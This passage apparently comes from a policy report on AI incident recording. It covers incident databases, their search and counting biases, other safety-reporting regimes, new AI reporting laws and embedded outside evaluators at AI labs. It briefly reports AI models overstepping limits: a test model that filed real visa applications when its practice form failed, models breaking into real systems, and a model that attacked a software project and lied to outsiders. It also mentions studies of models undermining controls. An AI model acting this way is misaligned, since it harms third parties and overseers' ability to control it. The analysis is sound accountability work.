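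Annotators had applied a second scheme, which covers types of harm, to 214 incidents. The scheme's designers kept refining the definitions and examples so that annotators would agree more often, but some disagreement remained. Two people classify each incident independently before others review their work, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*.

Databases of chemical accidents tend to record the technical cause and leave out the management decisions behind it. AI databases tend to lack the technical cause, because journalists who report an incident can interview the victim and name the company but rarely learn which version of a model was running or why it failed.

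### What became of issues and variants

The editors have been trying to solve some of these problems since 2022. By then, they had a backlog of reports about dangerous systems that had not yet caused a known harm. For example, they had received at least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians, but no report of a particular person being misidentified. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed calling such a risk an "issue" and listing it separately.

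They also expected some systems to fail in the same way thousands of times, which would overwhelm the editors. They therefore proposed the term "variant" for an incident with the same system, similar harm and the same causes as one already in the database. Each variant would have its own number, added to the number of the original incident. A prefix would show which organisation had assigned the number, so countries could run their own databases and still refer to one another's entries.

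The 2026 guide keeps the category of issues under its old name, though Paeth and colleagues had planned to bring it into line with the OECD's "hazards". The guide also keeps variants, but with more exceptions. According to the guide, if editors don't know which system was involved, linking two separate incidents is usually safer than treating one as a variant of the other. Editors can also create a new incident when recording the event as a variant would hide something important, such as a different location.

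Incidents 1477 and 1478 are similar frauds in Florida. In each, scammers used AI-generated pictures of a family's missing dog to ask for payment of a vet's bill. Giving each case its own entry preserves details that might help someone recognise the fraud, but it also makes the editors' workload grow with the number of cases.

The shared numbering system has been tested less, because the network of databases it was meant for barely exists. In June 2026, McGregor (2026) acknowledged in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that companies and governments had not begun sharing incidents as he had hoped. He thinks fear of lawsuits is the main obstacle for companies.

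### Searching for harm to workers

A record is of little use to someone who can't find it. Ledford tested how easily records could be found by looking for incidents in which AI had harmed workers. The OECD monitor has a label for workers, and a search for American incidents between January 2023 and August 2024 returned 600. The AI Incident Database had no such label, so Ledford downloaded all 721 incidents, searched the reports for seven terms such as "hiring" and "workplace", read the results, and found that only 57 incidents qualified.

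The OECD monitor's 600 entries can't be compared directly with the 57 incidents from the AI Incident Database, so they don't show that the monitor is ten times better at finding harm to workers. Software assigned the monitor's labels. Excluding future threats, as Ledford did for the 57 incidents, removes 35% of the monitor's entries and leaves about 390. The label also covered engineers under pressure to build AI systems and people whose jobs AI had changed. The 57 incidents, by contrast, came from the entire AI Incident Database and had passed a much stricter test.

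The search term "scheduling" found six incidents, all about labour, but these were only about a tenth of the 57. "Compensation" found 33, of which only 11 were relevant, because the word also appears in stories about payments to customers. Ledford could not measure how many labour incidents none of the seven terms found. A story about an algorithm that cut drivers' pay, for example, might not use any of them.

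Journalists' choices affect the results too. Articles about the same incident may present it as a labour dispute, a technical fault or a story about a famous company. When Amazon's experimental recruiting tool turned out to discriminate against women, some articles blamed the data it had learned from, while others suggested that such algorithms were better judges than people. Ledford also suspects that the press covers some industries too heavily. Journalists wrote a lot about the Hollywood strikes over AI, for example, and the monitor listed workers as affected in 70% of its future threats in arts and entertainment.

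Better labels would help, but editors can't anticipate every question. In ten years, a researcher may want to find a kind of harm that has no name today. Keeping the full text of the reports makes that search possible, even if it takes a lot of reading.

### Estimating what two lists miss

Comparing two independent lists of incidents can help estimate how many a database has left out. Biologists use this method to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many fish in the next catch have marks.

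The numbers in this example are invented. List A has 400 incidents and list B has 300, with 200 in both. List A therefore includes two-thirds of the incidents on list B. If it also includes two-thirds of all incidents, there must have been 600:

*N* = (*A* × *B*) / *C* = (400 × 300) / 200 = 600

*N* is the estimated total, *A* and *B* are the lengths of the lists, and *C* is the number of incidents they share. Together, the lists contain 500 different incidents, so about 100 are missing from both.

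This works only if an incident on list B is no more likely than any other to be on list A. Two lists that both rely on the news don't meet this condition. Suppose there were really 1,200 incidents, but journalists covered half of them. List A finds two-thirds of the 600 in the news, and list B independently finds half. The lists again have 400 and 300 entries, with 200 in common, and the formula again gives 600. That is the number of incidents in the news, so the estimate misses the other 600.

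Even the estimate of how many incidents appeared in the news would probably be too low, because both lists are more likely to include a case that made headlines around the world than one in a small local newspaper. The lists would therefore share more entries than they would by chance.

Missed matches instead make the estimate too high. If the lists describe 50 of the 200 shared incidents so differently that nobody recognises them as the same, the apparent overlap falls to 150 and the estimate rises to 800. Anyone comparing the AI Incident Database with the OECD monitor would risk both kinds of error, and would first have to decide how to treat hazards.

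Comparing the AI Incident Database with the MIT tracker can't show how many incidents are missing, because all the tracker's incidents come from the database. The formula would always give the number of incidents already in the database. A better second list would come from organizations that learn about failures without relying on the news, such as hospitals or insurers.

### What journalists and editors notice

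Reported AI incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and there were more in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024, according to TIME, which used figures from the AI Incident Database. The magazine attributes part of the rise to greater media attention.

Editors' choices also affect what the database records. The database gained 108 incidents between November 2025 and January 2026, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), and 148 between May and July 2026, according to Atherton's roundup for that period. At least 15 of the 148 were from Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election there and searched back through the local press to find earlier cases.

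The cluster of incidents from Kosovo reflects a close search of its newspapers rather than a sudden crisis. The database may be missing many incidents in other small countries whose newspapers no editor has read so closely. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

The same batch included a wrongful arrest in Maryland from June 2021. Editors are still adding old events, so the counts for recent years are incomplete. Comparing this year with last year can therefore be misleading even if press coverage stays the same.

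News coverage could also fade as a kind of harm becomes common. Suppose there are 100 voice-cloning scams in one year and journalists report half of them. The next year there are 1,000, but journalists have lost interest and report only a tenth. The database would gain 50 entries the first year and 100 the second, so the annual count would double while the number of scams grew tenfold. If journalists reported only 4% of the 1,000 scams, the count would fall to 40 and the problem would seem to be shrinking.

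Some evidence suggests that attention shifts in this way. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), a study using the OECD monitor, sorted press reports into 14 themes. Some themes grew as a share of the coverage, some shrank, and others came and went. But a theme's share can shrink just because journalists are writing more about something else. To find out whether journalists stop reporting a harm once it becomes common, researchers would need to know how often it happens, which they can't learn from news reports.

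The monitor's overall figures are also hard to interpret. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a talk about the same data, reported that incidents were increasing but remained a stable share of all AI-related events. According to the monitor's website, the share has gone down, though the two sources may cover different periods. In either case, the share depends on how much other AI news there is, so it could fall in a year with many product launches even if there were just as many incidents.

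A better measure would compare harm with use. In McGregor's example, the number of crashes involving self-driving cars can rise because more of them are on the road, even if each mile is getting safer. Companies hold most of the usage figures for chatbots and image generators.

### Who keeps the records going

The AI Incident Database stores the full text of each report rather than only a link, so much of its evidence survives when a publisher moves or deletes a page. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to preserve the original wording and not to summarise or improve it. Anyone can also download the whole database. McGregor (2026) reports in *Funding the AIID* that the database sent out enough data in November 2025 for nearly 80,000 complete copies. Most of that was probably ordinary browsing or automated traffic, but even a few saved copies would allow the record to outlive the website.

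However, the surviving record would mostly be what people wrote about an incident. A collection of articles would not have preserved the video from Cruise's taxi or the crash data on Tesla's servers, which were much better evidence than any article.

Saved copies of the OECD monitor may lack information that is on its website. In 2024, Ledford found that the monitor's bulk download left out the field showing whom each incident had affected, so this information was available only by searching the website.

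The AI Incident Database also depends on a small number of people. According to its blog, Kate Perkins read about the project in a magazine in 2021, began submitting reports as a volunteer, and became an editor the following year. McGregor's slides from May 2026 list only Daniel Atherton in the credit for the editing team. If he left, the project would lose much of its experience with difficult cases. The written guide should reduce that loss, but it makes most notes about editors' reasoning optional, so a future editor may find an odd decision with no explanation.

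Funding is another weakness. McGregor wrote in January 2026 that the project had always had a tight budget and that hosting costs had jumped the previous month. He doubts that charitable grants suit routine maintenance, so he is seeking sponsors among companies that help others manage risk and comply with rules. Sponsors get early access to data and "direct input into the development of the database".

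This could give the project a steadier income, but it creates a conflict of interest. A company that sells advice on AI risks benefits if those risks look common, just as an AI developer would benefit if they looked rare. McGregor does not suggest that sponsors can decide what counts as an incident, but a public rule against it would still be worth having.

### Do developers use the databases?

McGregor began the project because he thought companies repeated mistakes for lack of a shared memory. He now writes that it has helped thousands of researchers, educators and engineers build better and safer systems. But he doesn't name a company that changed a product or delayed a release because of an entry. Nor do the audits by Paeth, Ledford and Russo and their colleagues, which examined how well people can record and find incidents, not what developers do with them.

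The database's influence on standards is easier to trace. According to McGregor, it contributed to the early work behind the OECD's common framework for reporting incidents, which led to work at two international standards bodies. This is the founder's account, but it is plausible because the people involved worked closely together. A shared definition could eventually affect many companies, even if their engineers never open the database.

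Publicity alone has not stopped lawyers from filing documents with citations invented by AI. They have done this since at least 2023, and many of the cases made the news, but Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026 still lists at least nine incidents involving false citations or quotations in court documents. More lawyers now use AI, so the mistake may have become less likely with each use. Still, some of the lawyers in these incidents probably knew about the risk and didn't check, because they were busy or trusted their own tool.

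Checking relevant incidents before a release might work better than expecting people to remember them. In August 2026, the AI Incident Database published a case study on matching past incidents to an organisation's planned uses of AI. A company could test this by showing matching incidents to a random half of its product teams before their release reviews, then comparing what the two groups changed.

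## Who must report, who may read and who may redact

Public AI incident databases rely mostly on journalists, while the logs and transcripts that could explain a failure usually stay with the company. A government can order the company to report the failure, or the company can let outside evaluators examine it. But whether anyone else learns from the failure also depends on who holds the report, who may read it, and who may change or redact it. American safety agencies have answered these questions in several ways over the past fifty years, and their experience helps us judge the new rules for AI.

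### Confidential reports from pilots

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed them to do. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake at the same airport and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

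The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, began collecting reports of such near misses in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA handed the job to NASA, which cannot punish them. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

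NASA's analysts read each report and may phone the sender with questions. They then return the strip of the form with the sender's name on it, as proof of filing. Before adding a report to the public database, they remove the names of people and airlines and reduce the date to a month. If a report describes an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

The FAA has promised not to use these reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it can still put the violation on the pilot's record. But it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot filed a report within ten days, the violation was not deliberate, and the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

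This system keeps the sender's identity secret but publishes the lesson. Once the name is gone, nobody can ask the sender for more detail or check the story against the flight data. The number of reports is also a poor measure of how common a mistake is, because a pilot who expects a penalty has an extra reason to file.

### Public investigations

After a crash, the airline must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately. The airline and the manufacturer contribute engineers to the investigation, but the board keeps their lawyers and insurers out. It then publishes a docket, a file of the evidence that includes interviews, photographs and test results. By law, it may publish a transcript of the cockpit voice recording but not the audio. If a company objects that a document contains a trade secret, the board must hear the objection, but it can publish the document anyway to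 protect public safety.

Federal law also bars lawyers from using the board's report, including its opinion about the cause, as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. They can still use the facts that its investigators collected, so the investigation doesn't protect a company from being sued.

The board cannot make anyone follow its recommendations, but it publishes each one with the reply and a grade, such as "open, unacceptable response". After two trains collided in Connecticut in 1969, it recommended automatic systems that stop a train when the driver misses a signal. Congress made them compulsory only in 2008, after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people, and railways finished installing them at the end of 2020. The recommendation took half a century to succeed, but it outlasted the careers of most of the people who wrote it, and Congress did not have to rediscover the idea when it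 was ready to act.

### The Chemical Safety Board

Congress created a similar body for chemical accidents in 1990. The Chemical Safety Board costs about $14 million a year, publishes its investigations and tracks its recommendations, but it cannot fine anyone. Congress also told it to issue a rule making companies report serious accidents, which it did not do until 2020, after a court ordered it to. Plant owners now have eight hours to report an accidental release that kills or seriously injures someone or causes substantial damage.

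In 2025, the White House proposed closing the board by the end of September 2026, arguing that it duplicated the work of other agencies. This is partly true, since the environmental and workplace safety regulators also investigate chemical accidents. But those regulators mainly look for broken rules, whereas the board can ask whether the rules were good enough. Congress, which decides each year whether to fund the board, refused several requests to abolish it during Donald Trump's first term and refused again in January 2026, when it funded the board for the rest of the financial year.

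The board's published reports would survive its closure, because engineers around the world have copied them. But closing it would end unfinished investigations, scatter the staff who know the cases, and leave no one with the job of asking companies what they had done about its recommendations. A custodian that is independent of the industry it investigates can therefore still rely for its funding on politicians who would rather not pay for it.

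### Reports that only the regulator could read

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires makers of medical devices to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, normally within 30 days. It publishes most of these reports in a database that doctors and researchers use. From the late 1990s, to spare its staff from reading thousands of near-identical reports, it let some manufacturers report familiar problems in bulk summaries that did not appear in the database. Manufacturers still had to report deaths in the ordinary way.

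In March 2019, Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News reported that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the separate channel since 2016. For surgical staplers, the public database had 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions for 2016, while the separate channel had nearly 10,000. A surgeon who checked the public database would have seen less than 1% of the total. The FDA closed the channel within months and released its contents, more than five million reports from the previous two decades. It later tightened its rules for staplers.

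The regulator had the figures all along, and nobody had destroyed any records. Surgeons could not have worked out how dangerous a stapler was from the full count, because a report to the FDA doesn't prove that the device caused the harm, but they would have had reason to ask. The case shows that a problem the manufacturer has reported to the government is not necessarily on record for everyone else.

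Since 2021, the federal road safety regulator has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving and advanced driver assistance. It publishes the data, but a company can claim that parts of a report are confidential business information. These parts include the software version, whether the car was operating under the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative, a short description of what happened. For years, Tesla had its crash narratives blacked out, while Waymo, which runs robotaxis, let the public read its own.

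Without the narrative, researchers can count crashes and sort them by place and severity, but they can't tell whether the car ran a red light or another driver hit it from behind. Redacting the narrative can also harm a careful company, because readers may suspect the worst of a crash that was not its fault. The regulator can read everything a company submits, but this did not help at first with Cruise, whose reports left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. The regulator later fined Cruise $1.5 million for the omission.

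| System | Who must report | Who holds the reports | What the public can read | Who can withhold details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's aviation reports | Nobody, but reporting brings limited immunity | NASA | Reports without names | NASA |
| Transportation accidents | Airlines and other operators | National Transportation Safety Board | Evidence, conclusions and replies to recommendations | The board, after hearing the company |
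| Chemical accidents | Plant owners, within eight hours | Chemical Safety Board | Investigations and recommendations | The board |
| FDA's summary channel, until 2019 | Device makers | FDA | Almost nothing | FDA |
| Automated vehicle crashes | Manufacturers and operators | Federal road safety regulator | Crash data, sometimes without a narrative | The company, by claiming confidentiality |

### The new reporting laws for AI

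One of the two reporting duties in the European Union's AI Act, Article 73, applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help to decide who gets a job or a loan. Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. A serious incident is one that leads to death, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. The provider must also investigate the incident, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. If such a rule had covered Bing's chatbot, Microsoft might have had to tell the authorities before changing it.

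Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed this year to postpone the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. Until the law classifies systems as high-risk, the duty to report their failures has little practical effect. A separate duty, already in force, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice gives them between two and 15 days for a first report, depending on the type of harm, and asks them to keep incident records for at least five years.

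California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two require a death or injury, caused either by unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) or by the developer losing control of it. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, such as help with a biological weapon. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

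| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for the first report | Recipient | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Effectively postponed to December 2027 or later | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National authority | No public register |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | EU AI Office | No public register |
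| California's SB 53 | In force | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | State Office of Emergency Services | Anonymous yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly report by the office |
| H.R. 9333 | Bill | None, because reporting would be voluntary | To be settled by NIST and others | Possibly a national database |
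| H.R. 9477 | Bill | 7 days | US Department of Commerce | Not settled |

California exempts incident reports from its public records law. The state's yearly summary of them will be anonymous and aggregated, and must not reveal trade secrets or endanger public safety. Anonymous summaries may work when there are hundreds of incidents, as in aviation. With only three or four in a year, a description detailed enough to learn from might identify the company.

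SB 53 has a better rule for the safety plans that large developers must publish. A company may redact trade secrets or sensitive security details, but it must describe, as far as it can, what kind of information it removed and why. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years. That preserves the evidence for a time, but Unocal kept its leaks at Guadalupe quiet for much longer.

### Proposals in Congress

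The United States has no general federal law on reporting AI incidents. McGregor favours the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), or H.R. 9333, which three members of the House introduced on 18 June. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, develop a voluntary programme. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* summarises the aim as common definitions, shared reporting standards and a national database.

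The bill may deliver less than that. Under a substitute text from the House Science Committee (2026), dated two days after the bill's introduction, NIST "shall seek to convene" companies, researchers and agencies to consider developing a process for voluntary reports. NIST could comply by holding meetings, even if no database ever opened.

A week after H.R. 9333, Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced a compulsory alternative, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), or H.R. 9477. According to PYMNTS, companies would have to tell the Department of Commerce about certain dangerous incidents within seven days of discovering them, including attempts by a model to evade human oversight. The department would then have to inform Congress of the most serious incidents within 48 hours. Because Congress would also know about these incidents, the department could not easily keep an embarrassing report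 of one quiet.

A third bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set national rules for audits and incident reports to avoid a patchwork of state laws (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

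The White House has moved faster. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website between May and August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but searched for the real one when the practice form failed to load. The department did not process any of the applications, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. A new White House task force then said that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and put a defence official in charge of designing a process (Hoefer, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026). Three agencies also published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training.

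### Incidents that the laws would miss

On a plain reading, SB 53 would not have required Anthropic to report the visa applications, because they injured nobody and the model was not deceiving Anthropic. The law probably would not have required a report of Mythos 5's attack on a software project during the AISI test either. The model lied to outsiders rather than to its developer, and the maintainer stopped the code before it did any harm.

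Both cases would count as near misses in aviation, the kind of event NASA's system was built to collect. The EU's definition of a serious incident also requires actual harm. Lawmakers set the threshold high because staff who received a report of every odd chatbot output would soon stop reading them. But current laws also leave companies to decide whether to report events in which nobody was hurt, even though these carry the least legal risk to report.

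The deadlines also have a gap, because they start when the company learns of the incident. Anthropic's models broke into a real system in January 2026, but staff found the transcript only in August, so a 15-day deadline would have started then. This is fair, as nobody can report what they don't know, but it means a company that searches its transcripts thoroughly takes on more reporting duties than one that never looks. Requiring companies to search would close this gap better than shortening the deadline.

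### Evaluators inside AI companies

Companies have begun to let outsiders look for problems directly. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, the nonprofit that is also reviewing the AISI transcripts, access similar to that of its own risk staff. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable, but some of the evidence could help malicious actors or competitors, so the evaluators are supposed to see that evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic also says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate.

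Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in predefined categories, and it decides what falls into them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Other evaluators at Anthropic have less access and narrower rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with four organisations. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each has its own subject; METR, for example, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can ask them to redact material or delay publication.

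Two of the four have described their terms in detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that a team of six will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff will review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI must approve each staff member. The staff will be able to read the models' raw reasoning, though Transluce says their access is not "employee-like".

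| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it publishes | Its risk assessments | Two reports | One report, on released models only |
| What the company can keep out | Non-public information | Confidential information, and staff conversations that OpenAI won't confirm | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models |
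| What the evaluator can say about the limits | That Anthropic redacted material, and whether conclusions depended on it | How redactions and refusals affected its conclusions | What access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

Apollo's agreement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, forbids redactions made simply because a finding is unfavourable. This term is valuable, but it will be hard to enforce if the finding also rests on confidential information, as it often will. Apollo also can't publish something an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction protects readers from gossip. It also lets OpenAI hold back a true account that only an employee could give, though Apollo may then report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

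The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may matter most for Transluce. A company's newest models are often unreleased, and its staff may use them for months before anyone else does. However, OpenAI must let its board's Safety and Security Committee see Transluce's complete findings. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers, but it belongs to the foundation behind the company, so it is a weaker safeguard than a copy held by a regulator.

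Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September to give evaluators "employee-like access", but critics think the company has fallen short. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal chat. If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Such a rule would have made an inspector nearly useless at the Guadalupe oil field, where workers feared punishment for talking about the leaks.

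OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that evaluators can ask to talk to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz accepts that the evaluators are good choices and that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but agrees that this is not what Altman promised. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by early December, researchers at Von Arx's group, Nightingale, were warning that the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

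### What Anthropic redacted

METR's first results from Anthropic show how such terms work in practice. METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, which matters because some researchers fear that AI could soon improve itself faster than people can supervise. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers move faster.

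For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the "predefined categories" in press accounts of the October terms. METR had the right to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some of the missing evidence was hard to describe without revealing it.

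METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private report was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic considered a factor above two plausible, though it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators.

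The public statement was accurate but misleading, because 1.97 is only 1.5% below 2 and nobody can measure research speed that precisely. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models it had in July was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

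In 1957, the British government also published a summary of the Windscale fire that was milder than the full report, and readers had to wait 30 years to compare the two. In METR's case, readers learned within three months that the two versions differed, because METR had read both and had the right to publish. METR had less freedom with its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which the participating companies approved which non-public information it could disclose.

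Readers have to trust METR's judgement about redacted evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that this is a poor basis for safety standards. A financial auditor checks accounts against agreed rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other researchers might interpret it differently, but they can't correct METR's reading without the data. This objection is strongest when the evidence is ambiguous, and weaker for simple facts, such as whether a company ran a test it said it had run.

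### Does the fear of lawsuits keep failures off the record?

All of these arrangements assume that the company has written something down. McGregor argues that the law gives companies a reason not to. To win damages, a victim must prove that a product caused harm, so the victim's lawyer would ask for the company's list of harms caused by its AI, and a court can order the company to hand it over. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial about social media addiction, with around 2,000 similar lawsuits waiting for the result. McGregor expects courts to treat AI systems as products too.

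A company can lose money by writing a frank incident report even when the report would benefit society. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of being sued over an incident, and a frank internal report would add $5 million to what it pays if sued. Writing the report then costs it $500,000 on average. If the report lets engineers avoid a 10% risk of a second incident that would cost the company $3 million, it saves the company only $300,000 on average, so the company is better off not writing it. But if the second incident would also do $10 million of harm that the company never pays for, preventing it is worth another $1 million to other people. The $500,000 is not a loss to society, because it goes to the victims.

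McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing liability. In the United States, this could bring much of the discussion under attorney–client privilege. He sees this as a practical compromise. In the long run, he wants a "blameless" culture like aviation's, in which people report mistakes because they know the aim is to prevent future ones.

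One objection to McGregor's advice is that an interested party can use legal privilege to hide a record. The tobacco companies put lawyers in charge of their research files for this reason. An AI company that followed the advice with good intentions would be using the same legal tool, and outsiders could not tell whether it meant to hide anything.

Legal privilege protects what a client tells a lawyer, not the facts themselves, so a court can still order a company to produce its logs and its engineers to answer questions. This helps only if the logs still exist and the victim's lawyers know to ask for them, which took years in the Tesla case. Hidden records can also come out later, as the tobacco papers did, so a privileged report is better for memory than no report at all.

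But the advice also has a drawback inside the company. If lawyers pass on only the requirement, engineers may learn that a model must never open outside websites during a test, but not that a model once filed visa applications on such a site. Eames recommends linking a rule to an incident, and this rule would lack that link.

### What the older systems suggest

The aviation example supports McGregor's argument less clearly than he implies. Pilots became more willing to report after NASA took over, which suggests that fear of punishment stops people from reporting mistakes. But NASA's system protects people from their regulator and does not protect airlines from lawsuits by passengers. The closest equivalent for AI would be a body that took confidential reports from engineers and shielded them from punishment, including by their employer. SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers, but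 it does not offer immunity like the FAA's.

Companies also report a great deal when the law requires it. Medical device makers face many lawsuits, yet the FDA now receives more than two million reports a year. Under its rules, a report is not an admission that the device caused the harm, which removes some of the risk of filing one. But a duty to report doesn't by itself produce a useful record. Fear of lawsuits may still make the reports vaguer, and a company can choose bland words or claim that the narrative is confidential.

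American hospitals have tried something closer to the confidential model. A federal law passed in 2005 lets them send error reports to specialist organisations and keeps these reports out of most lawsuits. The government recognised the first of these organisations in late 2008. The law also provided for a national database, which did not begin publishing data until 2019. Hospitals may have learned a lot privately in the meantime, but outsiders have little way of knowing, and the available statistics show little or no sign that hospitals became safer.

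The recent AI cases fit McGregor's argument in one respect. Anthropic voluntarily disclosed the visa applications and its models' break-ins, which hurt nobody and gave few people grounds to sue. Cruise left out the dragging, and Tesla failed to produce its crash data, after crashes that injured or killed people. These few cases prove little, and the companies differ in other ways. But if liability keeps companies quiet, voluntary disclosure will produce many alarming reports from tests and few about people who were harmed, though victims most need those.

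Lawmakers could base a compromise on the National Transportation Safety Board's rules. They could require AI companies to give a regulator the logs and a factual account of each serious incident, and to publish as much of this as they safely can. In return, lawmakers could keep a company's own analysis of what it should have done differently out of lawsuits. Victims would gain facts that many of them cannot now obtain, but they would lose some evidence, possibly the most persuasive part, so the protection should not cover concealment or deliberate wrongdoing. The compromise only works if someone other than the company decides what counts as fact and what counts as analysis.

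### Starting with security incidents

McGregor advises governments to start by collecting reports of AI security incidents, in which someone attacks an AI system or uses one for an attack. Governments have collected information on software vulnerabilities for decades, and companies tolerate this because they benefit from knowing about the vulnerabilities. But a public register of product harms mainly creates trouble for powerful companies, and McGregor thinks it would be much harder to get through a legislature.

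Computer security also has a useful time limit on secrecy, which a redaction with no end date lacks. Someone who finds a flaw usually tells the manufacturer privately and publishes it after an agreed period, often 90 days, whether or not the manufacturer has fixed it. Each published flaw gets a number in a common catalogue, the CVE list. The catalogue nearly lost its operator in April 2025, when the US government renewed the operating contract only hours before it expired.

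A security register is a sensible first step. It would include Mythos 5's malicious code and probably the break-ins that Anthropic found in its own tests. It would leave out the case of the Dutch families whom officials wrongly accused of fraud, and that of a chatbot that encouraged someone to harm himself, because neither involved an attack. McGregor hopes governments will later extend the register to such cases. But companies that accept a security register because it helps them won't have that reason to accept the extension, so a law that starts with security should set a date for deciding whether to cover other harms.

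## Record designs that resist forgetting

A law can make a company report an AI incident, but the report may be useless ten years later. Someone may have altered it or deleted its supporting logs. A catchier version of the story may have replaced it, or it may sit unread in a database. Each problem needs its own record design, and most of these designs come from other fields.

| Problem | Design | Experience so far |
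|---|---|---|
| Someone alters or removes an entry | Append-only log | In everyday use for website certificates; only an idea for AI incidents |
| A company keeps its account secret and later changes it | Sealed report | In use in science and computer security; only an idea for AI incidents |
| Evidence disappears | Keeping prompts, logs, system version and model weights | Investigators have replayed incidents this way; few companies promise to keep everything |
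| The company holding the records fails | Independent custodian | In use for software; only an idea for AI incidents |
| Retellings depart from the facts | Separate sources, visible revisions, right of reply | In use in encyclopedias and scientific journals |
| Nobody consults the record | Required search, named owners, regular retelling | Similar steps tested in surgery, with mixed results |

### Append-only logs

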